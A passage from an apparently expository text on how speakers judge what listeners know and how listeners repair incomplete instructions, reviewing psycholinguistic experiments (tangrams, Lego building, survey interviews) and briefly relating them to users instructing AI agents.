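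Speakers who could take their time used words like "large" more often when the listener could also see the object used for comparison. When they had to start talking quickly, they used such words about as often whether or not the listener could see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own point of view and leave audience design for a second step, in which they check the plan against what the listener knows and revise it if there is time.

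An unnecessary "large" does very little harm, though, because the listener still finds the triangle. A hurried speaker has no strong reason to take the time to remove it. The result would be more worrying if rushed speakers had been as careless about words that sent the listener to the wrong object.

### Overrating one's own clarity

People also have to judge whether they were clear, and they tend to be too confident. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table for a listener to identify. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, but the listeners named only three out of 120. A tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps and finds it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks. The gap between expected and actual understanding is likely to be much smaller for ordinary speech, because tapping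 removes the tune and the words.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. In "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", for example, either the man or the woman could be on the bicycle. The speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood, and they consistently overestimated how often they had succeeded.

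Speakers seem to overestimate how well they are understood partly because they are the ones talking, and not only because of egocentric bias, the difficulty of imagining not knowing what they mean. Keysar and Henly also told some overhearers what the speaker meant, and these overhearers, who had the same knowledge as the speaker, did not systematically overestimate how well she was doing. In an interview with the University of Chicago Chronicle, Keysar compared the effect to people's feeling that a lottery ticket has a better chance when they have picked the numbers themselves.

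Even after being warned, the speakers still believed that their intonation had made the meaning clear. They overestimated their clarity less often when the ambiguity lay in a single word, probably because they could see that tone of voice cannot show whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one. In the sentence about the man and the bicycle, a well-placed pause might convey the intended meaning, so it is easier to believe that it has. A manager who wants to know whether an instruction is clear might therefore do better to ask a colleague than to reread it, even if the colleague already knows what she wants.

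These studies all concern whether a listener will know or understand something, but a 1999 paper by Pamela Hinds looked at ability. She asked experts, people with some experience and novices to predict how long beginners would take to complete a complex task. The experts made the worst predictions because they underestimated how long beginners would need, and methods meant to correct the underestimates did little to help them. People with intermediate skill may have been the best judges. In a second study, Hinds controlled how much expertise people acquired, and those with more again predicted worse. This makes it less likely that experts underestimate simply because they are more optimistic people.

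Her participants only predicted times, so the study does not show how experts would have worded an instruction. But an expert who expects a beginner to finish quickly is unlikely to write out the steps that slow beginners down. In the office example, such an expert would overestimate the novice's 20% chance of succeeding with the short instruction.

Listeners can be overconfident too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated how well they had understood what a speaker meant, and did so more when he spoke Spanish than when he spoke Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers were more overconfident about Northern Jiangsu Chinese. A familiar-sounding language made people more confident, and the extra confidence went with more overestimation. This matters when a speaker keeps an instruction short and relies on the listener to ask questions, because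 a listener who thinks he has understood has no reason to ask.

### Names that only the speaker knows

Invented names provide a better test of whether speakers keep track of what a listener knows, because nobody can guess what the names refer to. Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar used them in a 2007 experiment, which *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression* (Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues, 2011) describes. A director learned names for 24 unfamiliar shapes. In some pairs the matcher learned 18 of the names alongside the director, and in others only 6, while the director learned the rest alone. The director then had to get the matcher to select one shape out of three. Because the director knew every name, only the matcher's knowledge varied, as Keysar's criterion requires.

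Directors used names much more often when the matcher had learned them. But directors who shared 18 names with their partner also used more of the names that only they knew. Wu and Keysar proposed that people go by how much they and the listener have in common overall, rather than tracking each item separately. When the overlap is large, people treat their own knowledge as a fair guide to the listener's. This shortcut would be right for 75% of the names in the pairs that shared 18, but according to Live Science's *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication*, matchers who shared more knowledge with their director were twice as likely to ask for clarification.

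Daphna Heller, Kristen Gorman and Michael Tanenhaus repeated the experiment and found the same basic pattern, but they also looked at what came after each name. When the matcher knew the name, directors usually said only the name. When only the director knew it, they mostly either described the shape or gave the name followed immediately by a description, something like "the molget, the spiky one with a tail". Their analysis suggested that directors had planned the description from the start rather than adding it after noticing a mistake. Wu and Keysar had counted such phrases as names the listener couldn't know, but a matcher who hears the whole phrase has enough information to find the shape.

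Directors may have said the name to teach it, so that they could use it alone if the shape came up again, or they may have said it in case the matcher knew it after all. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reports that speakers often combine a name with a description when they are unsure whether the listener knows the name. But directors in this kind of experiment may be fairly sure what the matcher knows. When Gorman and colleagues asked directors after a similar task which names they had learned with their partner and which alone, the directors were right 97% of the time. Teaching is therefore the more likely explanation for many of these names, unless directors find it harder to remember who knows what during the task.

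The reply refutes the claim that speakers treat all names alike once they share enough of them. The effect of overlap remains, since Heller and colleagues also found that directors used more names with partners who knew most of them. The reply also doesn't fully explain why Wu and Keysar's matchers asked so many questions. Perhaps an unfamiliar word at the start of a phrase is enough to make a listener interrupt, even when a description is about to follow.

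Gorman and colleagues then looked at how speakers keep track of what a listener knows. They take from William Horton and Richard Gerrig the possibility that speakers rely mostly on ordinary memory. On this account, thinking of an object brings back the occasion on which the speaker learned its name, and if the listener was there, the speaker uses the name. This is simpler than Clark and Marshall's diary, which the speaker consults before saying anything and which would take a lot of work to maintain.

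In the first experiment, 30 pairs learned names such as "Grampent" for pictures of monsters and robots. They learned half the names together, and the director learned the other half alone while the matcher played a computer game and listened to music through headphones. The directors rarely used a name by itself unless the matcher had learned it with them. Sorting the names by category, so that the pair learned either all the robots' names together or none of them, made only a modest difference.

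In the second experiment, the director and matcher learned the shared names separately. The director knew exactly which names the matcher had learned but had no memory of learning them with him. Directors then found it harder to choose between names and descriptions. This fits Clark and Marshall's view that having been present together is the best evidence of what another person knows. It also suggests that being told what a listener knows is a poor substitute, even when the information is complete and correct. For example, a manager who has read a list of the terms a new colleague was taught may still forget, while writing to him, which terms were on it.

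Matchers in the name experiments could speak, so a director's first turn is hard to judge without knowing what she expected the matcher to do. If she says "the molget" to someone who has never heard the word, she may have overestimated what he knows. She may also have decided that trying the name takes almost no effort and that he will ask if he doesn't recognize it, which would be sensible if he reliably asks. Word count can't distinguish these explanations, because she says the same words in both cases.

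Lau and colleagues recorded the speaker, which removes that ambiguity because the speaker can't count on the listener to reply. Recording also removes the listener's frowns, unfinished questions and silences, which a speaker would normally use to correct a bad estimate of the listener's abilities. Such an experiment can measure how far off a speaker's first guess is, but not how long she would take to correct it in conversation.

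## Experiments in which speaker and listener converse

When both people can talk, researchers can see how quickly the speaker corrects her first estimate of the listener's abilities and how many words the correction takes.

### Six rounds with the same figures

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had eight pairs of students arrange the same 12 tangram figures six times, in a new order each time. In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn, and most of the drop came between the first and second rounds. One director first said that a figure looked like an angel flying away, with two arms, and ended up calling it "the angel". The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

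Descriptions also got shorter within each round, partly because fewer cards were left to confuse with the right one. They shrank by 4.6 words with each figure placed in the first round, but by only 0.4 words in the sixth. Sixth-round descriptions had less room to shrink, at about 8 words, but the decline also halved as a share of average length, from about 11% per figure to 5%. It should have stayed the same if only the number of cards left mattered. Pairs seem to have settled on descriptions that worked whichever other cards were on the table.

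The matchers often helped the directors with the descriptions. In the first round, they asked for more description on 36% of placements and offered a detail for the director to confirm on 37%. Both rates were 3% or lower by the sixth round. One matcher rejected a long description of a person carrying something and suggested "the guy that's pointing to the left", which the director used in the next round.

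Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these results by a principle of least collaborative effort, according to which speaker and listener try to keep down the total work they do between them, from the first attempt until both accept that the listener has understood. Older theories held that the speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will identify the thing she means. Under the collaborative principle, a speaker may offer a phrase she knows is inadequate because she is short of time, because the full description is too complicated to take in at once, or because she knows too little about the listener to choose well. The manager in the office example does this when she sends the short instruction because she expects a novice who gets stuck to ask.

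### Postcards of New York

Tangram figures are new to both people, so neither starts out as the expert. In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark used postcards of New York landmarks instead. Some participants knew the city and others did not, and either could be the director or the matcher, which gave four kinds of pair.

Pairs who describe tangrams to each other have to build their common ground one figure at a time. But a New Yorker who finds out that her partner also knows the city can start using hundreds of place names right away.

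Isaacs and Clark found that each partner could judge almost immediately how well the other knew the city, mainly from the names and descriptions the other used. A director who says "the Citicorp Building" shows that she knows the city, while one who describes it as a tall building with a slanted top probably doesn't. The matcher's reply is just as informative. If he accepts the name at once, he probably knows the building, and if he asks whether it is the one with the slanted top, the name was not enough.

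The partners then adjusted to each other. Experts talking to novices relied less on names and more on what anyone could see in the picture. They also supplied some of the knowledge novices lacked, for example by giving a name along with a description. Novices picked up these names and used them in later rounds, which made the pair more efficient. The expert's estimate of the novice was therefore changing both because she was finding out what he already knew and because he was learning more.

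Names seem to be a good sign of knowledge. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people take trivia quizzes and write descriptions of pictures on the same subjects. People who did better on a quiz made more specific statements, such as naming the author in a photograph (a correlation of 0.45). Those who scored above 90% made three times as many specific statements per description as those who scored below 50%. The length of a description was a poor guide (a correlation of 0.10). But Bower and colleagues had told people to reveal anything specific they knew, whereas in conversation an expert who avoids names to help a stranger may sound like a novice.

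Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus measured what experts believed their partners knew before and after a conversation. They made two students experts by training them until they knew everything about a fantasy game, including the invented names of its creatures and of the marks on the creatures' bellies. Each expert then guided other students through the game. The next day, each expert did a matching task with one student they had guided and one whom the other expert had guided. The student directed the expert in matching 12 cards. Before and after the task, the expert rated how likely the partner was to know each name.

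When the experts had guided the partner themselves, they were right about 80% of the names both before and after the task. With an unfamiliar partner, they were right about 68% before the task and 79% after it, so one conversation about a dozen cards brought them to nearly the same accuracy as having met the partner before.

The starting figure of 68% is barely above what an expert would have scored by answering "doesn't know" every time. According to the paper's tables, the unfamiliar partners knew only about a third of the names, so that answer would have been right about 67% of the time. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus point to signs of egocentric bias, because 43% of the names that experts expected an unfamiliar partner to know were ones the partner did not know. But the experts expected these partners to know very few names, and they much more often made the opposite mistake of assuming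 a partner did not know a name that the partner did know.

| Judgements about unfamiliar partners | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrongly thought the partner knew the name | 7% | 1% |
| Expert wrongly thought the partner did not know it | 24% | 20% |

The conversation almost eliminated the overestimates but left most of the underestimates, probably because the students often didn't show what they knew. For 48% of the items whose names they remembered, they gave a description instead of the name, and the experts took descriptions as a sign of ignorance. Someone who uses a name very likely knows it, but someone who describes the item may just find that easier.

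The experts acted on their new estimates in a second card game, using names almost only for things the partner could name. They were probably more attentive than most speakers, though, because the researchers asked each of them to rate partners' knowledge 48 times. The sample was also small, with only two experts.

A person's use of one name can also reveal a lot about which others they know. When a student referred to the last creature in the game as "King Floogelor", the expert was surprised and raised his estimate of how likely the student was to know each name, since only a player who had got through the earlier levels could have learned that one. Because this was a single case, Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus ran a second experiment online, with an automated partner that participants took for another player. When the partner gave a name together with a description, participants inferred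 which other names it was likely to know. Similar reasoning could explain why Isaacs and Clark's partners recognised a New Yorker after so little talk.

Speakers also adjust to a listener's language ability. Wu and Cai describe a 2023 study by Tal and colleagues in which parents told a picture-book story to their own children, aged one to six. With younger children, parents more often said "the boy" or used a name where "he" would have been shorter. In a companion study, adults did this more often with a second-language learner than with a native speaker. This suggests that speakers respond to how competent they think a listener is, not just to the listener's age. However, the parents had known their children for years, so the first study gives little evidence of how fast speakers make such adjustments.

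### When the partner changes

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports an experiment on how directors who have shortened their descriptions with one matcher describe the same figures to a new one. Each of 32 directors described tangram figures to one matcher for six rounds, then to another for six more. During the first six rounds, the second matcher either sat silently beside the director, watched her and her figures by video from the next room, sat behind her where he could hear but not see the figures, or did something unrelated elsewhere.

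| Second matcher's role in the first conversation | Words per figure, last round with old partner | Words per figure, first round with new partner | Time for new partner's first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director | 9 | 15 | 70 seconds |
| Watched by video | 11 | 23 | 128 seconds |
| Heard but could not see | 10 | 46 | 217 seconds |
| Was absent | 8 | 30 | 196 seconds |

The director's wording also changed. In the last round with the old partner, 81% to 93% of her first mentions treated the description as already agreed, as in "the stair climber". The share was 86% with a new matcher who had sat silently beside her, 50% with one who had watched by video, and 10% with one who had been absent. With the absent matchers she went back to phrases like "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs". Directors always introduced the very first figure to the silent companion as something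 he already knew, before he had shown that he did.

The matcher on the video link had seen and heard the same things as the matcher at the table, and the director knew it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that having the same information is not enough, because the director also needs reason to believe that the listener was paying attention and considered himself part of the conversation. She could see the man beside her following along, but the one next door might not have been listening. The evidence for this difference is a little weaker than for the others. The video groups came from a different university, although they did about as well as the rest in the first six rounds. The difference in the number of words narrowly missed statistical significance, but the differences in time and wording were significant.

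Oddly, directors needed more words for people who had overheard everything, but had not seen what the words referred to, than for people who had heard nothing. Perhaps the overhearers had imagined the wrong figure for each description, and the directors had to correct them before going on.

Speakers sometimes keep an agreed name when they no longer need it. In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark had directors describe cards showing everyday objects. "Shoe" was enough when only one card showed a shoe, but when several did, the director needed a more precise word, such as "loafer". After the researchers removed the other shoes, directors often kept saying "loafer" to the same partner. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes David Olson's 1970 theory that speakers choose words only to distinguish the thing they mean from the alternatives in front of them. On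 that theory, the directors should have returned to "shoe" at once.

Brennan and Clark call the agreement a conceptual pact, meaning that the two people have settled on a way of seeing the object as well as a word for it. Directors were more likely to go back to "shoe" when a new partner took over, which fits the idea that a pact applies only between the people who made it. Continuing to say "loafer" causes little trouble here, since anyone can find a loafer when there is only one shoe. A private name such as "the angel" would cause more trouble if the director used it with someone who had never heard it.

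The change of partner was obvious in these experiments because a new person sat down. Speakers often get no such warning that their usual words won't do. In a 2002 paper, William Horton and Richard Gerrig argued that audience design requires a speaker to notice that this listener needs something different, and then to know what to change. Their directors became better at adjusting as they experienced more changes of partner. Their account would help explain why speakers can look careful in one experiment and careless in another. A manager who has never seen a new colleague open the wrong file may not realise that "the sales report" needs explaining, though she would readily explain it if she did.

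### One instruction for several listeners

When a speaker addresses several people at once, words that suit one listener may not suit another. Si On Yoon and Sarah Brown-Schmidt studied this by having a director agree on names for figures with some partners and then speak to a group that included people who did not know the names. When the group had one listener who knew the names and one newcomer, directors designed their descriptions for the newcomer, which Yoon and Brown-Schmidt called "aiming low."

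A 2019 paper reports experiments with larger groups. Directors could keep track of what as many as four partners did and did not know. When they spoke to three or four people together, they based their descriptions on the group's combined knowledge and no longer simply fitted them to the least knowledgeable listener.

Both policies can be sensible, because an expert's time also matters. In the office example, the long instruction reduces a novice's expected loss from failure by 7 units and takes the speaker 3 units of extra effort, a net gain of 4. If each expert who has to read it loses 2 units, the long instruction is worth sending to one novice and one expert. With two experts the gains and losses are equal, and with three the speaker should send the short instruction and let the novice ask. If a failure lost 100 units instead of 10, the long instruction would save 70 units and would be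 right for any group of ordinary size. Yoon and Brown-Schmidt's directors were describing pictures, where mistakes do little harm, so people might aim low for longer when mistakes do more.

A speaker can avoid the trade-off by giving a name and a description together. An expert can stop listening after the name, and a newcomer can use the rest. This works better in speech than in long written instructions, where the expert may have to read everything to find out which parts she can skip.

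### The speaker's own ease and ordinary memory

Descriptions might get shorter simply because the director has had practice. On this view, she says "the angel" in the sixth round because the phrase comes easily to her, and she would say it to anyone. The apparent audience design would be a side effect of her convenience.

Practice with one matcher helped directors somewhat with the next. The directors whose second matcher had been absent used 41 words per figure in their first round with the first matcher and 8 in their last. With the newcomer they went back up to 30, so they kept about a third of the saving. Over the next five rounds, their descriptions shortened at much the same rate as they had the first time.

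Those word counts cover everything the director said about a figure, including answers to the matcher's questions, so the newcomer's questions could account for the extra words. But they can't explain why directors stopped treating their descriptions as already agreed, since the researchers judged this from the director's opening phrase for each figure.

Two other findings count against practice as the main cause. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that, in experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer in the 1960s, people shortened repeated descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder, which gave them just as much practice but no sign that anyone had understood. And in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), general practice at describing figures did not make new descriptions shorter. Speakers who first described a hard-to-name tangram late in the game used, if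 anything, slightly more words than speakers did earlier in the game.

It is harder to tell whether speakers consult a model of the listener or rely on ordinary memory. Horton and Gerrig suggest that they rely on memory. On their account, a familiar listener reminds the speaker of the words she used with him before, so she doesn't have to consider what he knows.

In a 2005 test of this idea, Horton and Gerrig had each director work with two matchers in turn. In some groups, the director described all the cards in certain categories, such as birds and dogs, with one matcher and all those in other categories, such as fish and frogs, with the other. In other groups, each matcher got some cards from every category. Finally, the director described all the cards to each matcher. Directors fitted their descriptions to the listener better when the categories had been separate. They had the same amount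 to remember either way, but it is easier to associate a person with a whole category than with a list of individual animals. Gorman and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found only a modest benefit from sorting names this way.

Wu and Cai cite experiments in which people who knew two dialects of English talked to partners with different accents. The speakers said "apartment" more often to a partner who sounded American, and when two partners alternated, they chose words to suit whoever was listening. Wu and Cai take this as evidence that speakers keep a model of each partner. But an American voice could bring American words to mind without any such model, so the result also fits Horton and Gerrig's account, in which memory is enough to explain how speakers adapt.

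Gorman and colleagues provide a better test, because some of their directors knew which names the matcher had learned but had no memory of learning them with him. These directors were worse at choosing when to use a name alone than directors who had such memories, as the memory account predicts. But they still used names alone more often for things the matcher could name than for things he couldn't, so speakers can act on what they know about a listener even without a memory of learning it together.

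In another experiment from the same research group, which Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus summarise, directors learned the shared names with one person and then worked with another, who they were told had learned the same names. These directors avoided names their partner did not know nearly as well as directors who kept their original partner. They could not have been relying on memories of the new partner. Learning the shared names with someone and the private ones alone may have been enough to make the two sets easy to tell apart.

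Directors were less sure of themselves, however, and more often added a description even to names the new partner knew. They were probably not trying to teach the names. When Gorman and colleagues told directors that each picture would appear only once, which left no reason to teach, directors combined names with descriptions more often. Uncertainty about the listener is therefore a better explanation, and adding a few words of description is an easy way to deal with it.

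## How listeners repair an incomplete instruction

Even a speaker who judges her listener carefully will leave some gaps in her instructions. Suppose a manager asks a new colleague to circulate the sales report but doesn't say to whom. The colleague has five options.

| What he can do | Example | What the manager finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | He sends it to the six regional managers | Nothing, unless she checks or somebody complains |
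| Act and watch for correction | He fills in the addresses while she looks on | His guess, before the email goes |
| Offer a guess | "To the regional managers?" | His guess, and that he is unsure of it |
| Ask about one part | "Who to?" | That he understood everything except the recipients |
| Say that he has not understood | "Sorry?" | That something went wrong, but not what |

Researchers can count the last three in recorded conversations because the listener says them aloud. A silent guess shows up only if it turns out wrong and someone notices, so recordings can't show how often listeners guess silently.

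### Repair in everyday talk

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) reports that speakers in a large collection of taped conversations corrected themselves far more often than listeners corrected them. One reason is that the speaker gets the first chance. Listeners nearly always let her finish, and often wait a moment longer in case she notices the problem. When a boy playing water tag counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", the other children let him get to ten before one of them asked, "Eleven?"

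Even a listener who knows the right word often only points out the wrong one and lets the speaker correct it. When Ken mentioned a "waiter", Al replied "Wait-er?" and Ken changed it to "waitress". Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean a pattern in how people arrange their turns, which need not reflect what anyone wants.

Schegloff and colleagues point out that a listener who understands a speaker well enough to correct them can also carry on without doing so, and usually does. If a manager asks for a change to the April figures in a report when she plainly means March, a colleague who knows the report will probably fix the March figures without comment. Listeners seem to correct speakers more often in conversations between parents and children, and perhaps in any conversation with a beginner, though Schegloff and colleagues base this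 mostly on casual observation.

Requests for repair differ in how precisely they locate the problem. "Huh?" is the least precise, "Who?" is more precise, and "You mean…?" followed by a guess is more precise still. People sometimes abandon a request partway through and make a more precise one. One listener, on hearing that a visitor would stay until Monday, began to repeat the phrase, got as far as "Til", and then switched to "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow".

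Most requests for clarification concern something the speaker said, but a listener who receives an incomplete instruction needs to ask about something the speaker left out. Schegloff and colleagues describe a separate group of questions for this. For example, when Ben says that some people are having a garage sale, Ellen asks "Where?" although he has not mentioned a place. "Who to?" is another such question. The researchers rank these questions as stronger than those about words the speaker used, presumably because the listener must have followed the sentence to see what is missing.

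In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) looked for the same patterns outside English. They filmed relaxed conversations between friends and relatives in 12 languages from eight language families, including Lao, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 requests for repair, about one every 1.4 minutes.

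The last three options in the table accounted for an average of 92% of the requests in each language, and most of the rest combined them. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* lists 31 languages that have an interjection much like "huh?" for making such requests.

Dingemanse and colleagues concluded that listeners make the most specific request for clarification they can. They estimated that the chance of a request being of the "Huh?" type was 39% in good conditions, 78% when there was noise, and 76% when the listener was busy with something else. People therefore used "Huh?" most when they were likely to have caught the least. When a first request did not clear up the problem, the next had at most a 20% chance of being of this type.

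A specific request takes the listener more effort than "Huh?" does. Written out, requests like "Huh?" averaged about 4 characters and offered guesses 13. But a specific request saves the speaker work, since she can answer a guess with "yes" but usually has to repeat herself after "Huh?". On average, the request and the answer together were about as long as the utterance they repaired.

The researchers could not observe how much each listener had understood, so they inferred it from the noise and distractions. Some of the people who said "Huh?" in a quiet room could perhaps have been more specific. Many of the requests also dealt with mishearing, which is a different problem from a missing detail. Friends at dinner have little to lose by asking, but a new colleague may worry about looking slow, so an office could have far fewer questions than one every 1.4 minutes.

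### Listeners who cannot ask

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how much the chance to ask matters in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). While a director and a matcher arranged tangram figures, an overhearer who could not ask questions tried to arrange the same figures by listening to them. Overhearers made more mistakes than matchers, even when they heard the whole conversation, and did worst when they started listening after the pair had settled on names for the figures.

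The directors, matchers and overhearers all began as strangers, so a shared past with the director cannot explain why the matchers did better than the overhearers. Schober and Clark's explanation is that a director describes a figure until her matcher has found it and then moves on, and an overhearer who still needs a detail cannot ask for it.

Overhearers may also pay less attention, which could explain some results of this kind. In *Remembering conversation in group settings* (2024), overhearers recalled less of a conversation than the people taking part, but they had been playing computer chess at the time. Schober and Clark's overhearers, however, had a good reason to listen because they had to arrange figures of their own.

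Other people's questions can help a listener who can't ask his own. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes experiments by Jean Fox Tree in which overhearers identified figures better from a conversation between two people than from one person's description. The conversations seem to have helped because they included more than one description of each figure. Likewise, a new colleague might learn more from an old email thread in which somebody asked about the report than from the original instruction alone.

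In Clark and Krych's *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (2004), a director told a builder how to assemble ten models, each from six to eight Lego blocks. Some pairs could talk, but the director could not see the blocks. Other directors recorded their instructions, and builders later worked from the recordings, pausing and rewinding as often as they liked.

| | Director and builder could talk | Builder used a recording |
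|---|---|---|
| Models with an error | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks wrong | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Building time per model | 183 seconds | 245 seconds |

Builders who worked from recordings got about one block in eight wrong, which was enough to spoil nearly two models in five. The instructions seem to have been mainly at fault. The builder with the worst recording got all ten models wrong, and a second builder given the same recording got nine wrong. That is only one recording, but the most accurate pair in the recorded group also did no better than the least accurate pair who could talk.

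The listeners in Lau and colleagues' study did much better with recordings, but they only had to choose a picture from a set in front of them. A builder has to get every block right, and one misplaced block may make the next instruction misleading.

### Acting where the speaker can see

In a further 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks as well as talk. These pairs took an average of 90 seconds per model, compared with 194 for pairs whose director could not see the blocks. They also used fewer words (213 compared with 450). Pairs who could talk rarely made mistakes, whether or not the director could see the blocks. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

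Clark and Krych found that most of the saving came from builders showing what they meant to do. They would hold a block just above where they thought it went and wait for the director to say yes or tell them to move it. In the videos the researchers analysed in detail, this made up 40% of the builders' actions. On five models the builder spoke only one word. On the model they timed most closely, pairs spent 5% of their time checking that a block was in the right place, compared with 21% when the director could not see it.

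Acting first was safe in the Lego task because a block can be removed, and because the director knew what the finished model should look like and was watching at the right moment. In the office, filling in the address line while the manager watches is like holding the block in place. Pressing "send" and waiting for complaints is unsafe because nobody can take the figures back from a customer.

A spoken answer can also reveal a misunderstanding. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach starts pointing them out. She then explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. If he had gone away to make a list, she might not have noticed the misunderstanding until he brought it back.

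### When a silent guess hides an error

Silent guessing works well when speaker and listener have the same grounds for the guess, as the manager and her old colleague do. A wrong guess does little harm if someone notices it early and can easily undo it. It is dangerous when the result looks normal. If the new colleague neatly formats last month's report and sends it to the right people, neither he nor the manager has an obvious reason to check it.

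Survey interviews provide some of the best evidence on misunderstandings of this kind. In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and doesn't explain what the words mean. If a respondent asks what a question means, the interviewer may answer, "Whatever it means to you." The aim is to give everyone the same question, but people may still understand the same words differently.

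In 1997, Schober and Frederick Conrad compared standardised interviews with flexible ones, in which interviewers could explain the official definitions. Respondents answered by telephone on behalf of invented people, using descriptions of those people's homes, jobs and purchases, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was about spending on household furniture. The official definition of furniture excluded lamps, so a respondent whose character had bought a floor lamp could easily say yes by mistake.

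When the invented case clearly fitted the words of the question, respondents were almost always right in both kinds of interview. When the fit was unclear, as with the lamp, they were right 28% of the time in standardised interviews and 87% in flexible ones. Accuracy improved both when respondents asked for help and when interviewers offered it unasked. Interviewers need to be able to step in because a respondent who is sure that a lamp is furniture won't ask for help.

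The flexible interviews took much longer. The researchers had also written the unclear cases to be difficult, so the 28% figure is a poor guide to ordinary surveys. In a study published in 2000, however, Conrad and Schober interviewed a national sample of people twice about their own purchases and housing. The first interview was always standardised. Respondents changed their answers more often when the second was flexible, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better. Some had evidently misunderstood the questions the first time without showing it.

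If someone misunderstands a question and simply answers yes, the interviewer can't tell that he needs help, so she can correct him only by explaining the definition to everyone. If he answers "Yes, she bought a lamp", the interviewer can see the mistake. Likewise, a manager can check little when a colleague reports that he has "sent the report round". If he names the file and the recipients, she may catch a wrong guess that he never doubted.

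### Repair by telephone, email and keyboard

Clark and Brennan point out that which kind of repair takes the least combined effort depends on the medium. Face to face, people can see and hear each other and reply at once. Email allows none of this, but the recipient can reread the message and the sender can revise it before sending it. Their account suggests the following about the ways a listener can point out a gap to the speaker.

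| Repair | Face to face | By telephone | By email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and watch for correction | Easy, if the speaker can see the work | The listener has to describe what he is doing | The speaker sees a draft or the finished result, perhaps hours later |
| Offer a guess | A few words or a pointed finger | A few words | A new message and a wait, but "yes" may settle it |
| Ask about one part | A few words | A few words | A new message and a wait |
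| Say "Sorry?" | Very little effort for the listener | Very little effort for the listener | Almost useless, since he can already reread the message |

In a 1984 study by Philip Cohen, tutors told students how to assemble a pump, by telephone or by keyboard. On the telephone, a tutor would mention a small blue cap, wait for the student to find it, and only then explain where it went. Tutors at a keyboard tended to put both steps in one message. Clark and Brennan explain that typing and changing turns take more effort than speaking, so people try to do more in each turn. Clark and Brennan therefore expect more misunderstandings at the keyboard, and more work to repair them.

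The speaker also has more reason to give a full instruction at the start when questions disrupt the work more. In the earlier office example, where every stuck novice asked for help, a question carried a penalty of 2 units, and the short instruction was the better choice up to a 79% chance that the listener was a novice. Suppose a question sent by email carries a penalty of 6, because the work stops until the manager replies. The average penalty for getting stuck is then 10, the same as for failing outright, and the threshold falls to 43%. This agrees with Clark and Brennan's view that writers should take more care over a message when misunderstandings are harder to repair.

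Some written questions never get an answer. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that users often began repairs that nobody completed. Colleagues probably reply more often, because strangers on a public forum have no duty to respond.

Suppose the manager emails her instruction at nine and has heard nothing by three. According to Clark and Brennan, silence after an email is ambiguous because the recipient may not have received, read or understood it, or may have decided not to answer. He may also have understood it and be waiting for access to the mailing list, or be halfway through the wrong file. If they had been talking in person, a few seconds of silence would have prompted her to ask what was wrong.

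A listener who replies "I'll send the March report to the six regional managers at four" gives the speaker a chance to correct the file, the recipients or the time before the report goes out. A reply of "OK" would show only that the listener had read the message. People often repeat details back when they matter. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

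A user who gives an AI agent an instruction and comes back an hour later has the manager's problem, and by then the agent may have taken many steps based on one wrong guess. Many agents display their actions as they work, so the user can see the work in progress, just as Clark and Krych's directors could see the Lego blocks. This helps only if the user is watching and can tell a wrong step from a right one, as the directors could with the finished model in front of them.

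## Experiments with a computer as the partner

Users usually have some idea of what an AI agent can do before it starts. Psychologists can isolate the effect of such beliefs more easily when the partner is a computer. They script everything the partner says, tell some participants that it is a program and others that it is a person, and compare how the two groups speak to it. Because the partner behaves the same way for everyone, any difference between the groups must come from what participants believe. This comparison is rarely possible with real listeners, because a less able listener also asks more questions and makes more mistakes.

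A scripted partner never misunderstands, so these experiments can't show what people do when a machine gets an instruction wrong. More recently, researchers have paired people with AI models that do make mistakes. These live exchanges are closer to real use, but both the partner's behaviour and people's beliefs about it vary.

### Copying the partner's words

Two people discussing a piece of furniture tend to settle on the same word for it, such as "sofa" or "couch". Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) consider several reasons why one speaker copies another's word in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*. Hearing "couch" makes the word easier to bring to mind, whoever said it. Copying can also be polite, because answering with "sofa" might sound like a correction. A partner who says "couch" evidently knows that word but may not know "sofa", so copying can also be a form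 of audience design. In a 1997 study by Bortfeld and Brennan, native English speakers adopted a non-native speaker's phrase for a rocking chair, "the chair that can go back and forth".

These explanations make different predictions about computers. If people copy a word because it comes easily, they should copy any partner equally. If they copy to be polite, they should not copy a computer more than a person, because people tend to be polite to computers but have no reason to be more polite to them than to people. If they copy to be understood, they should copy a computer more than a person, and a less capable computer more than a capable one.

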